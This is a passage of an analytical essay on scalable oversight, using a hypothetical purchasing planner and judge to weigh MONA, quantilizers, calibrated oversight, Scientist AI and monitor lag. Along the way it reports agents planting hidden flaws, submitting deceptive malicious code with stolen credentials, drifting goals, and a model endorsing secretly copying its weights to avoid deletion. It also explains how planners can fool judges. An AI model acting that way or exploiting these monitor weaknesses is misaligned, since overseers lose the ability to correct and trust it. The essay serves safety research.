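This helps explain why the earlier examples of spam filters and conference reviewers didn't reassure Byrnes. Developers correct AI agents much as they correct spam filters, by seeing what goes wrong and changing the reward or the training environment. He expects this to keep working, and to make a lot of money, until an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and hide its behaviour. Peer review has one advantage over an AI judge, because an author can't submit thousands of versions of a paper to find out what the reviewers will miss.

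### Looking only one step ahead

A team at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy in 2025 called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a planner gets credit for a step that leads to a reward much later. MONA instead trains the planner to optimise one step at a time, giving it credit only for the immediate reward and for the judge's opinion of how useful the step will turn out to be.

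Suppose the purchasing planner could persuade the company in March to stop keeping copies of old contracts, which would make it easier to hide a price increase in June. Ordinary training would reinforce the March step if hiding the increase earned a reward in June. Under MONA, the June reward does not reinforce the March step, so the planner learns to take that step only if it earns approval in March.

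MONA doesn't help if the planner can fool the judge in a single step. If the planner writes a valve contract with a hidden price increase and the judge overrates it, training will reinforce that immediately. A planner that tries thousands of versions of one contract can find the judge's mistakes without planning beyond that step.

The planner loses some performance because it won't learn long-term strategies whose value the judge can't see. Byrnes notes that the MONA team and the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton use strikingly similar language to describe AIs using effective strategies that people don't understand. The MONA team considers this a danger, while Silver and Sutton consider it a benefit. Byrnes thinks that MONA is too limiting and that real AGI will probably need long-term goals. One commenter expects companies to train agents on tasks that last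 a year or more and are hard to split into short steps.

An equally capable judge might reduce this loss, since it could recognise the value of more of the planner's ideas. But the judge would then have to do the long-term planning that MONA removes from the planner, so Byrnes's original objection would apply again.

### Sampling from the good plans

Jessica Taylor proposed limiting how selective the planner is. Her *quantilizer* starts from an ordinary source of plans, such as the contracts a human buyer might propose. It ranks them by score and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of taking the best. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the source.

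If human buyers propose a ruinous contract one time in 100,000, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1 per cent will choose one at most one time in 1,000. This holds even if the judge gives every ruinous contract the highest possible score, so the company has some protection from the judge's undiscovered mistakes.

In return, the company gives up some of the best plans. If the scores are accurate and follow a bell curve, the average plan in the top 1 per cent is about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million is about 4.9 above it. Drawing from the top 0.1 per cent raises the average to about 3.4, but it also raises the maximum risk of a ruinous contract to 1 in 100. Even a risk of 1 in 1,000 per contract accumulates, again giving a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 independent contracts.

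Turner asks where the ordinary source of plans would come from, and whether any cut-off would give mostly good ones. For routine purchases, the company could use its old contracts. Those would help little if the only supplier of a part went bankrupt and the company needed a plan that nobody there had tried. In language-model training, the original model serves as the source, and the penalty for moving away from it has an effect similar to a quantilizer's. An AI that had never learned from people would lack such a source.

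### Becoming stricter after each mistake

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose adjusting how cautious the system is as results come in. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, several judges score each plan and also score a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The system chooses the plan with the highest value of

$$U-\lambda\Delta,$$

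where $U$ is the planner's own score and $\Delta$ is the total difference between the judges' scores for the plan and for the fallback. The higher $\lambda$ is, the more cautious the system. After each decision, $\lambda$ changes by $\eta(\ell-\alpha)$, where $\ell$ is 1 if the plan did harm and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the company will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment.

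With a target of 5 per cent, a harmful contract raises $\lambda$ by $0.95\eta$ and a harmless one lowers it by $0.05\eta$, so 19 harmless contracts offset one harmful one. If more than one contract in 20 did harm, $\lambda$ would keep rising until the system always chose the fallback, which the method assumes is harmless. The long-run rate of harm therefore can't exceed the target, even if the planner is hostile.

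Overman and Bayati tested this on a programming agent secretly instructed to plant flaws in some of its work. The judges were weaker models that saw only part of the surrounding code. The rate of harm stayed close to the target, but when the target was strict, the system solved only about half as many tasks as the agent did without oversight. Oversight reduced performance less in one text-based adventure game, where the loosest target cut ethical violations by about two-fifths without lowering the agent's score.

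In the programming test, the judges seem to have added little. On the published figures, if the company had ignored them and chosen at random between the agent's most thorough attempt and the safe fallback, with the odds set to give the same rate of harm, the share of tasks solved would have been lower by about one percentage point at most. The guarantee comes from the feedback after each decision, so it holds even with poor judges, though the system then has to use the fallback more often.

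Getting that feedback may be the hardest part. The experimenters knew which programs contained planted flaws because they had arranged for them, but the company might not notice the price increase even in month seven. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee survives limited delays and random errors in the feedback, but they acknowledge that in practice true results may arrive rarely or come from another judge that can be wrong. They also say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The system becomes stricter only after it has seen some harm, which is too late if the first harmful plan is irreversible.

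## Can a judge keep up with a planner that goes on learning?

By month six, the purchasing planner knows which supplier exaggerates its stock and which manager at another firm can approve a discount. It may also have found ways of buying valves that nobody had thought of when the company chose its judge. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes concludes that a judge can't easily assess such a planner's decisions without the planner's knowledge, and may no longer be the judge the company trusted once it acquires that knowledge.

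### The price of one random check

If a somewhat weaker judge examined only 0.1 per cent of the planner's decisions, it could match the planner's work by running many copies of itself and thinking for longer. Byrnes objects with the example of an AI that has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. Each decision builds on what the AI has learned so far, so a supervisor can't assess one in isolation. He concludes that checking 0.1 per cent of the decisions is hardly easier than checking all of them by redoing the project up to that point.

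Suppose the valve project consists of 1,000 decisions, each of which depends on all the earlier ones, and the judge picks one at random. If it already has the context, the check costs one review. If it has to work through every earlier decision first, there are 499.5 of them on average, so the check costs about 500 reviews. More generally, if catching up on an earlier decision costs a fraction $c$ of a full review, one check in a project of $N$ decisions costs on average

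$$1+c\,\frac{N-1}{2}.$$

Byrnes's conclusion requires $c$ to be close to 1, or higher if the judge has to repeat the planner's own search. If $c$ is 0.05, the check takes about as much work as 26 reviews, and if it is 0.01, about 6. When the planner has compared 200 versions of a contract, the judge often needs only the chosen version and the reasons for it. Many decisions also depend on only a few earlier ones, so the judge can check an order for printer paper without knowing about the valve negotiations.

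Catching up also makes the judge more likely to come across a bad decision. If one of the 1,000 decisions is bad, an isolated check finds it at most 0.1 per cent of the time, while a judge that properly reviews everything up to a random point has about a 50 per cent chance of reaching it. Further checks then take much less work. Even if $c$ is 1, ten random checks by the same judge take about as much work as 910 reviews in total, because it has to catch up only once. Byrnes is right that a spot check can take nearly as much work as a full review, but most of that is the one-time work of catching up, which the company can try to reduce.

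### Reading the record afterwards

A complete written record should make it easier for a judge to catch up, but it can be too long for a person to read in full. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to work through. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or more than 30 working years for all of them.

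The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI raised the agents' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and the work used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators struggled to check. Single messages and snippets of reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context, much the same difficulty Byrnes describes. One reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

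METR also found that the AI readers often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-looking description. The reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR saw no specific sign that the readers were lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had been.

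Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, found that AI readers catch most misbehaviour in controlled tests, but an investigation like METR's also requires them to work out how thousands of actions fit together. METR thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' mistakes, so missing context wasn't the only problem. Still, the investigators couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI. Reading the record took far less effort than we would expect from Byrnes's argument, but the result was less reliable than a proper review.

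### Summaries and judges that follow the work

The company could give its judge a summary instead of the full record, but whoever writes the summary has to decide what matters before anyone knows which decision the judge will check. A note that a supplier is "always late in January" may become "sometimes late" in the next version and disappear from the one after. If each monthly rewrite keeps 90 per cent of the facts the judge will need, about 53 per cent remain after six. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this gradual loss of accuracy *memory drift* and illustrates it with a preference whose strength changes over repeated summaries, but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

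If the planner writes the summary, the judge also gets the planner's interpretation. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, discuss the same problem with code that AI agents submit for human review. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of assessing it independently. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time. METR's experience suggests that AI reviewers are vulnerable too. The purchasing judge could form a view of the contract before it reads the explanation, much as Saunders has his judge score an action first. It would still need the background facts, though.

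A judge that follows the project from the start never has to catch up. If reading along takes 0.05 of the effort of a review per decision, it takes as much effort as 50 reviews over the whole project, plus about one review for each check. With ten checks, the total is about 60 reviews, compared with about 260 for ten new judges that each start from nothing. The judge that follows along is also ready to give a verdict before the planner signs.

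Some developers already have AI systems read nearly everything. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9 per cent of the company's internal coding traffic, while at Anthropic people read roughly thirty summaries a week. Byrnes's picture of a tiny sample therefore fits the human reviewers better than the AI ones. But a monitor can read every session and still fail to follow the project. If it starts afresh each time, it could read all forty sessions in which the planner made the company dependent on one supplier and find nothing wrong in any of them.

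A judge with all the facts may also fail to use the latest ones. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) examines cases in which an agent has the current information but acts on an older or incomplete version. For instance, a judge might read both the original contract and the March amendment, yet still use the original price in June. Better retrieval doesn't fix this, because the judge already has the amendment. How common such failures are is uncertain, because a model from a different family agreed only modestly with the AI judge that labelled them.

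Over many months, the record may come to reflect the planner's judgement. Carlucci and colleagues describe how code written by an agent becomes part of the material that people and AI systems use to tell normal code from abnormal. A consistent blind spot in the agent can then end up in the tests that should reveal it. Similarly, if most of the contracts on file are the planner's, a steep increase in month seven may start to look like a standard term.

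### How much deployed systems learn in late 2026

Byrnes is mainly concerned with systems that learn far more on the job than current ones do. He describes open-ended learning as coming up with new ideas, selecting the ones that work, and building on them indefinitely, as scientists do when they leave old mistakes out of new textbooks and the next generation starts from there. In 2025 he judged that public AI models hardly did this. They could build on ideas within one conversation, but they didn't permanently learn what they worked out there.

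Leading models still generally stop learning once they are deployed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026 that a leading model's weights are frozen at deployment, and that what looks like memory is a separate database the model consults. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares such a model to a patient with amnesia who gets by with diaries and whiteboards. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* points out that such a system may pile up notes and still be no better on day 500 than on day one.

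Researchers are trying to store what a model learns in its weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports training Qwen3 models on invented facts and testing whether each fact survived 20 to 100 later additions. A model trained on a bare statement of a fact could recite it but not use it well. Training on varied restatements reduced the gap between reciting and using from 27.4 percentage points to 5.4. It is still unclear whether knowledge can keep accumulating this way.

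In November, Liu (2026) reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it hadn't seen. Liu describes accuracy as only rising over eight consecutive sessions. But *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) points out that the model withdrew its edit in five of those sessions, and that every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't add up. The work covers one family of models, and the newspaper found no independent replication. It shows that a model can sometimes improve itself, but not that it can keep building on its improvements for six months.

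Where the planner stores what it learns affects how much work a check takes. As long as the planner keeps its knowledge in notes, the company can give the judge the same notes, but if the knowledge is in the planner's weights, there may be no text to share. The company could instead copy the new weights into the judge, which would bring it up to date immediately but would also copy any change in the planner's goals.

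### Monitors built for the previous model

Developers already replace whole models, and their monitors can fall behind when they do. Carlucci and colleagues call this *model swap discontinuity*, where the agent's behaviour changes overnight but the monitor is still calibrated to the previous version. This could happen if a company gives employees a new model before it has finished testing the model or adapted its monitors.

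Other controls can weaken more slowly. A company might drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything real, or let exceptions to its permissions accumulate while its reviewers face more and more code. Each change may be reasonable but still leave less margin for error. The reviews also happen after the agent has finished a session, so a warning can arrive after the company has accepted the code.

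Carlucci and colleagues based this analysis on public documents about how AI companies are supposed to work and haven't confirmed that any of it happens in practice. Their method for studying gradual change also assumes that nobody is trying to evade the controls. A planner that deliberately exploited the period after an upgrade would be a more serious problem than the ones they describe.

Continued learning would make the gap permanent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how training and deployment would merge into one process, so that the system people use keeps drifting from the one the developer tested. If the company needs two weeks to recalibrate its judge for a new planner, and the planner's weights change every night, the judge is always about 14 versions behind.

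Carlucci and colleagues propose requiring companies to detect when a model outgrows its safeguards, and then either improve the safeguards or limit the model to what they can cover. The purchasing company could let the planner keep notes every day but update its weights only once a month, after testing the judge against the new version. The company would lose some of the benefit of continued learning, and the tests would have to include abilities the planner had only just acquired.

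### Learning about leverage without wanting it

Byrnes's second argument is that supervision is "inherently corrupting" because the judge has to learn the planner's new ideas. He expects a capable planner's motives to shift as it discovers new options and new ways of understanding the world, and the judge's motives could shift for the same reason. If he is right, each supervisor on the ladder from weak to strong AI could become less trustworthy by supervising.

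Suppose the planner discovers that it can lower prices by letting each supplier see the others' quotes. The judge has to understand the trick before it can assess whether the company should allow it, but it doesn't need to have the resulting leverage over suppliers as a goal.

Byrnes makes this distinction himself elsewhere in the post. Someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queuing gets you ice cream, but this makes them want to queue only if they already like ice cream. He argues that for a mind without human social instincts, facts about what others do or want are just more facts. His corruption argument therefore needs a further reason why learning the planner's concepts would change the judge's goals.

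Learning from the planner could plausibly change how the judge behaves. New options can change what it does even if its goal stays the same. A judge whose goal is for its price forecasts to come true may be harmless until it learns from the planner how to influence a supplier's prices. New concepts can also make a goal ambiguous. If the judge's goal is for the company to pay a fair price and it then learns about secret rebates, it has to decide whether "price" means the figure on the invoice or what the company pays in the end, which its training may never have settled.

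Learning could also change the judge's goal directly. According to Byrnes, this is a particular danger for language models, because training on text leads them to imitate what they observe. A language model judge that learned to predict six months of the planner's reasoning could pick up the planner's habits along with its knowledge. A brain-like judge would be less likely to imitate the planner, because it would treat the same reasoning as information about the planner. But its reward function would keep shaping its goals as it worked.

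A commenter on the post raised a related worry that some goals might not last when an AI changes itself. An AI that objects to committing murder itself won't necessarily build a successor with the same objection, while one that wants more people to live will want its successor to want that too. Changing yourself is a lot like building a successor, so a judge that cared only about getting its present verdict right would have little reason to make sure that it still cared tomorrow. Byrnes replied that an AI could want the world to keep some property continuously, and that this desire would carry over. But a judge with such a desire would care about the future, which the more modest goal was supposed to avoid.

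### What new knowledge does to today's models

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports the closest experiment to a judge reading a planner's record. Language-model agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when their context included records from weaker agents that had drifted, they often adopted the drift and failed to correct course. This is worrying because reading the records was enough to cause drift. However, the agents were trading rather than assessing another agent's trades, and a judge told to look for drift might do better.

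Notes about harmless work can also change how an agent behaves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a programming agent solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies that worked. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 per cent when given its notes. Its weights hadn't changed, so taking the notes away would restore the original behaviour. Perhaps advice about how to solve problems made the agent more likely to attempt whatever problem came next. Such a change would still be dangerous in a judge, but it isn't good evidence of a new goal.

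The same researchers tested how agents respond to records of past successes, using 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of the cases, leading models chose actions that had earned good feedback before but were bad for the user or the business. One medical agent merely reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. A purchasing judge could similarly learn to approve too readily if managers thanked it for quick approvals and complained about false alarms.

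The content of the memories also seems to matter. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents with no memories, neutral memories and biased memories. The biased memories changed how every tested model used its tools, while the neutral ones had little effect. So a judge may be able to learn many facts about valves safely, but be at more risk from the planner's opinions about which suppliers deserve special treatment.

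Changes to the weights are harder to reverse. Shao and colleagues found that models that trained themselves on self-generated problems became gradually less safe over 200 training steps. A computer-using agent that trained on its own failures no longer routinely refused harmful instructions.

*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* describes an attempt to isolate the effect of one new belief. Its author trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents about a research consortium that had concluded in 2027 that certain advanced language models are moral persons. When asked about an AI that stole from its user, the model sympathised with the AI in 38 per cent of answers, up from almost none before the training. In an interview about AI welfare, it applied the finding to itself, though the invented study hadn't included it, and endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. But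 it behaved much as before in five workplace scenarios, several of which involved conflicts between people and AIs.

The author doesn't claim that the model's goals changed, because that would require a way to tell goals apart from patterns of behaviour. The same caution applies to the other experiments. They show that new information can make a model behave worse, sometimes much worse, but none shows a judge acquiring a lasting new goal because it understood a planner better. Byrnes's corruption argument is therefore plausible but untested for the systems he has in mind.

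### New judges and experienced ones

The company can limit the risk by starting a fresh copy of the judge for each contract, so that no bad memories carry over from earlier ones. But each fresh copy has to catch up on the project. If the company gives it the old judge's notes to save time, the notes may pass on whatever changed the old judge's behaviour.

The company could also keep an experienced judge and test it for drift. Every month, it would give the same set of old contracts to the experienced judge and to a copy saved in month one, and look into any disagreement. Some disagreements would arise because the experienced judge had improved, since it knows more about the suppliers. People could identify these for routine contracts, but they would have much more trouble with contracts that rely on ideas the planner came up with recently. The month-one copy doesn't understand those ideas,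 so the company couldn't tell from a disagreement whether the experienced judge had learned something or had started to want something else.

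## Can a judge be as capable as the planner and have no goals?

If a judge had no goals to begin with, the company wouldn't have to worry that the judge had started to want something else. Byrnes's argument rules out such a judge, because one of its premises is that a system able to plan, search and learn uses those abilities towards some end. The most detailed proposal for a capable AI without goals is *Scientist AI*, which a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Scientist AI would explain and predict events without trying to bring any of them about. One of its jobs would be to estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm. Bengio and colleagues require a judge of this kind to be at least as cognitively capable as the system it guards, so it would have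 to match the planner.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If the company asked how likely a valve supplier was to fail this year, the answer might be 12 per cent.

The design is Bayesian. It weights each theory by how simple it is and how well it fits the data, then averages the theories' predictions. Suppose a supplier has stopped answering emails. The chance of a missed delivery is 2 per cent if the staff are on holiday and 60 per cent if the firm is nearly bankrupt. If the two explanations are equally plausible, the judge should put the chance at 31 per cent. Ordinary training often produces a judge that relies on one explanation, and a judge that relied on the holiday would approve the order. Each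 question has one correct answer given the data and the starting assumptions, so Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that answer and leave less room for answers that serve some other purpose.

They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to sort photographs by matching its probabilities to the data has no such preference, though it would acquire one if its developers gave one category twice the weight. In their view, an AI poses a serious risk of escaping human control only if it has goals, intelligence and *affordances*, meaning ways to act on the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals and very few affordances, since it could only report probabilities.

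Scientist AI's designers would fine-tune an existing language model to act as the judge as a stopgap, but eventually they want to train one from scratch. This is because a model that learns to continue human text also learns to imitate people, who have goals. Scientist AI could learn from much of the same text, but with labels showing who made each claim and when. If a supplier wrote in March that its valves never fail, the dataset would record that the supplier made this claim in March. Whether the valves fail would be a separate, unobserved fact for the system to estimate. A company using the system could ask about that fact directly, which should make the system less likely to tell people what they expect to hear.

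*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a requirement called *consequence-invariant* training, which adjusts the predictor only to fit a fixed dataset. Suppose a predictor acting as the judge warns that a supplier will fail, the company cancels its orders, and the supplier fails as a result. Training that rewarded the judge for its correct forecast would also reward it for causing the failure. Under consequence-invariant training, developers may add the failure to the dataset for a later version, as one more event to explain, but they may not use it to reward the current predictor or to choose between saved copies.

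The predictor also keeps no memory between questions. This removes a place where a long-term plan could build up, but the company would have to supply everything relevant from six months of purchasing with each question.

### From a probability to a verdict

To use the predictor as a judge, the company would run it inside ordinary program code that turns probabilities into verdicts. For a valve contract, the code might ask how likely the factory is to stop production if the company signs, and how likely if it doesn't. It would block the contract if

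$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}>\alpha,$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of a stoppage with the contract, $p_0$ is the probability without it, and $\alpha$ is a limit that people choose. If signing raises the probability from 2 to 10 per cent, the left side is about 1.7, so a limit of 1 would block the contract. The comparison with not signing matters because a factory that is about to run out of valves is in danger either way.

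Safety rules can be ambiguous. A rule against depending on one supplier might forbid having a single supplier for any part, or only having a single supplier overall. The predictor would assess a contract under both readings, and the code would block the contract if it was too likely to break the rule under either one. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar check on an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and treats it as complementary to safety measures for the whole system.

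This partly answers the earlier objection that accurate forecasts don't determine which plans to approve. People choose the limit and define the harm, so the judge needs no preference of its own about stoppages. But they still have to know which harms to ask about. If the code queries the judge only about stoppages, the answer won't reveal a price increase in month seven.

### What the proof covers

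Training could still produce a predictor with hidden goals by accident, since developers don't design a neural network's inner workings. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues tried to put a limit on the probability of this. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the safety check, would make some serious harm more likely than an acceptable level. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

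$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C\,R.$$

If we sort all possible predictors into groups whose members fit the training data about equally well, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training has favoured some over others. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for $R$ and 1,000 for $C$, the probability is at most one in a million.

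They argue that $R$ is tiny because the harms they have in mind would require either many false reassurances that fit together or a few enormous errors, and random mistakes almost never produce these. $C$ should be small because the training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence.

The claim that $C$ and $R$ are small is more doubtful than the inequality, and the paper supports it with arguments but no measurements. A network might predict well because it contains a planner, which alignment researchers call an *inner optimiser*, and training might then favour such networks for their accuracy. Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous inner optimiser would either show up in the system's written explanations or have to give a consistent pattern of wrong answers, which would worsen its fit to the data. But if only one training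 question in a million concerned the relevant dangers, getting all of those wrong would hardly change the fit. Bengio and colleagues concede that beliefs the system can't put into words might never appear in its explanations.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues gave another reason not to expect hidden agendas. A theory that includes one takes longer to state, and every ten extra bits of description make a theory about 1,000 times less likely before any evidence is considered. This is a good reason for the system to assign low probability to theories with hidden agendas, but a weaker reason to think that the network computing those probabilities has no hidden agenda itself.

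The proof also leaves out much of what the purchasing company needs. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which could easily include overlooking a clause in a contract. It also doesn't cover questions written to mislead the predictor, and a planner that words its contracts to get past the judge would be writing such questions.

As of late 2026, there seems to be no public test of a trained Scientist AI. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), by LawZero, the non-profit behind the research, calls the 2026 paper a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI, but that paper presents a mathematical framework. Even the process for labelling the training data has so far only a list of requirements and no finished algorithm. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources to help train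 and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports results on a related idea, which is to give safety checks for language-model agents a world model's predictions. Giving the predictions a larger role didn't steadily improve safety. Using them to constrain the agent could provide useful protection, but how much depended on the model and the environment. It also took far more computing power and sometimes left the agent completing fewer tasks. These results don't show whether a Scientist AI would develop goals, but they suggest that a judge without goals could still be mediocre.

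### Oracles, tools and the pull towards acting

The idea of an *oracle*, a powerful AI that only answers questions, is much older than Scientist AI. The broader term *tool AI* covers software that works something out and leaves people to act on it, as a route planner does for a driver. Bengio and colleagues say that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas they want to train the system in isolation from the start so that it is unlikely to develop any preferences.

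An oracle still affects the world, because people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle trying to maximise its long-term accuracy might do so by making the world more predictable. Even an oracle without that aim can make self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose the judge forecasts whether a supplier will fail, and the supplier's bank reads the forecast. If the judge puts the chance of failure at 80 per cent, the bank cuts off credit and the chance becomes 80 per cent. If the judge puts it at 10 per cent, the bank keeps lending and the chance stays at 10. Both forecasts are accurate, so the judge can't choose between them on accuracy, yet the choice largely decides whether the supplier fails. One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Another is for people to write down in advance how the code should choose, for example by preferring the safer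 forecast.

The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that tools come under commercial and technical pressure to become agents. A company that lets its software act will tend to outcompete one that has a person read and carry out every recommendation, because the person slows everything down. A system that can choose which data to look at, which calculations to run and which experiments to try will also learn more than one that can't, and making such choices well is a large part of being an agent.

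This could happen to the purchasing judge. At first it answers questions about the documents the company sends. Its answers improve when it can also open other files and email a supplier about an unclear clause. Then a manager tired of rejected contracts asks it to rewrite them. Each change is useful, and by the end the judge is writing purchasing plans. Bengio and colleagues concede that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the results.

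A company can resist the commercial pressure more easily with a judge than with a planner, because a judge that only blocks contracts is still doing its job. The technical pressure is harder to resist, since a judge that can't choose what to look at will miss things.

### Does hard thinking need goals?

Byrnes's reply implies that even a judge that only investigates has to plan what to think about next, and this would be true of Scientist AI too. A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements that might help with a question, as a proof sketch can help a mathematician decide whether a conjecture is true. The predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Bengio and colleagues want to put any agency that creative thought requires into separate code that people can audit and the predictor constrains. They therefore claim that the predictor has no goals,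 not that the whole system does no planning. But the Explainer is a trained network, so although auditors can read the statements it proposes, they can't easily tell why it proposed those and left out others.

Yudkowsky doubts that developers can get the useful part of planning without the dangerous part. In a 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he compared this to building a system that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones. The skills overlap so much that training for one produces the other. In his view, solving a hard problem means searching for actions whose results score well, and a system that can do this in one area can nearly do it in others.

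Ngo thought that a system trained mainly to predict would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. Evolution shaped people to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science, so an AI might match Einstein at science well before it could match the best people at gaining power. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this comparison but expected people to overestimate how far they could improve an AI's scientific ability without also making it good at gaining power. He also allowed that a shallow system might prove a hard theorem by memorising a huge number of patterns and searching very deeply, but he didn't think alignment research could be done that way.

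The danger may not depend on the system wanting anything. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation between Raemon and John Wentworth, discusses asking an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth considers all possible plans, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that work involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring them are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a search for plans that work doesn't take them into account. An honest oracle could therefore give someone a dangerous plan just because they asked for an effective one. People could read the plans and discard the bad ones, but they would have to recognise which ones were bad, and might have to read a great many before finding a good one.

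A commenter under the dialogue applied this to chess. If someone asks an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster, it might suggest asking him how his trip to Madrid went, because it has inferred that he had an affair and will lose the game to keep it secret.

Ngo replied that the argument has the same structure whether the task is to win at chess, cure cancer or take over the galaxy, yet chess programs win without seeking power. Something must make the harder tasks different, and the dialogue doesn't establish whether an AI could cure cancer without seeking power. Ngo agreed that a highly agentic AI would do these tasks better, but not that an AI has to be highly agentic to do them very well. Another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, agreed with Yudkowsky that any plan with large effects requires reasoning about consequences. But he thought such reasoning was frightening only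 when it served a bad goal, and that developers had a reasonable chance of avoiding one.

Wentworth's argument has less force against a judge, because a judge gives a verdict instead of a plan. The judge may have to imagine how a supplier could ruin the company, but the company doesn't carry out what the judge imagines. A single verdict to approve or reject carries at most one bit of information, so even a judge with bad goals has little influence. The judge gains influence if the planner keeps revising. If it rejected 999 versions of a contract and approved the one it preferred, its choice would carry about ten bits. Limiting the number of versions therefore limits the judge's power as well as the planner's.

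### Searching, being accurate and wanting results

Much of this disagreement comes from using "goal" to mean different things. A judge could search over thoughts, want accurate answers, or want particular outcomes in the world, and these differ in how useful and how dangerous they are.

| | Example | Does the judge need it? | How dangerous is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching over thoughts | Choosing which explanation of a cancelled order to test next | Yes, for unfamiliar plans | Not very, if the judge can only think and read |
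| Wanting accurate answers | Reading on until the evidence supports a verdict | Yes, for the question at hand | More dangerous if it extends to future answers |
| Wanting outcomes in the world | Preferring that one supplier does well | No | Very, unless the company wants the same outcomes |

A thermometer gives accurate readings without having goals, and a predictor trained on fixed data might be similar. But a judge that chooses what to investigate needs some way to favour choices that lead to accurate answers, so in that respect it behaves as if it wanted them. This is fairly harmless if the judge can only think and read and is concerned only with the present question, unlike the earlier judge that cared about its record. A judge that could also act might cause trouble even over a single question, for instance by emailing a supplier's bank to make its forecast of a failure come true.

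The judge has to know which outcomes the company considers harmful, but it can learn this from the question without caring whether those outcomes happen. Byrnes's premise that a capable system uses its abilities towards some end therefore holds for such a judge, but that end can be answering the question.

The harder question is whether training can produce a judge that searches well and answers accurately without also coming to want outcomes. Yudkowsky's comparison with cars gives some reason for doubt, because a judge that can search over thoughts already has much of what it needs to search over actions. But someone who can drive a blue car doesn't necessarily want to, so the comparison is better evidence that somebody could easily turn a judge without goals into an agent than that the judge would become one by itself.

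### A simple critic beside a clever world model

The human brain suggests another way to separate intelligence from wanting. Someone who has never taken heroin may know that it would feel wonderful and still not crave it. Their world model includes this knowledge, but the critic, which makes options feel attractive, learns largely from experience, and they have no experience with heroin. If the critic predicted future pleasure and were as capable as the world model, reading about heroin could be enough to create a craving.

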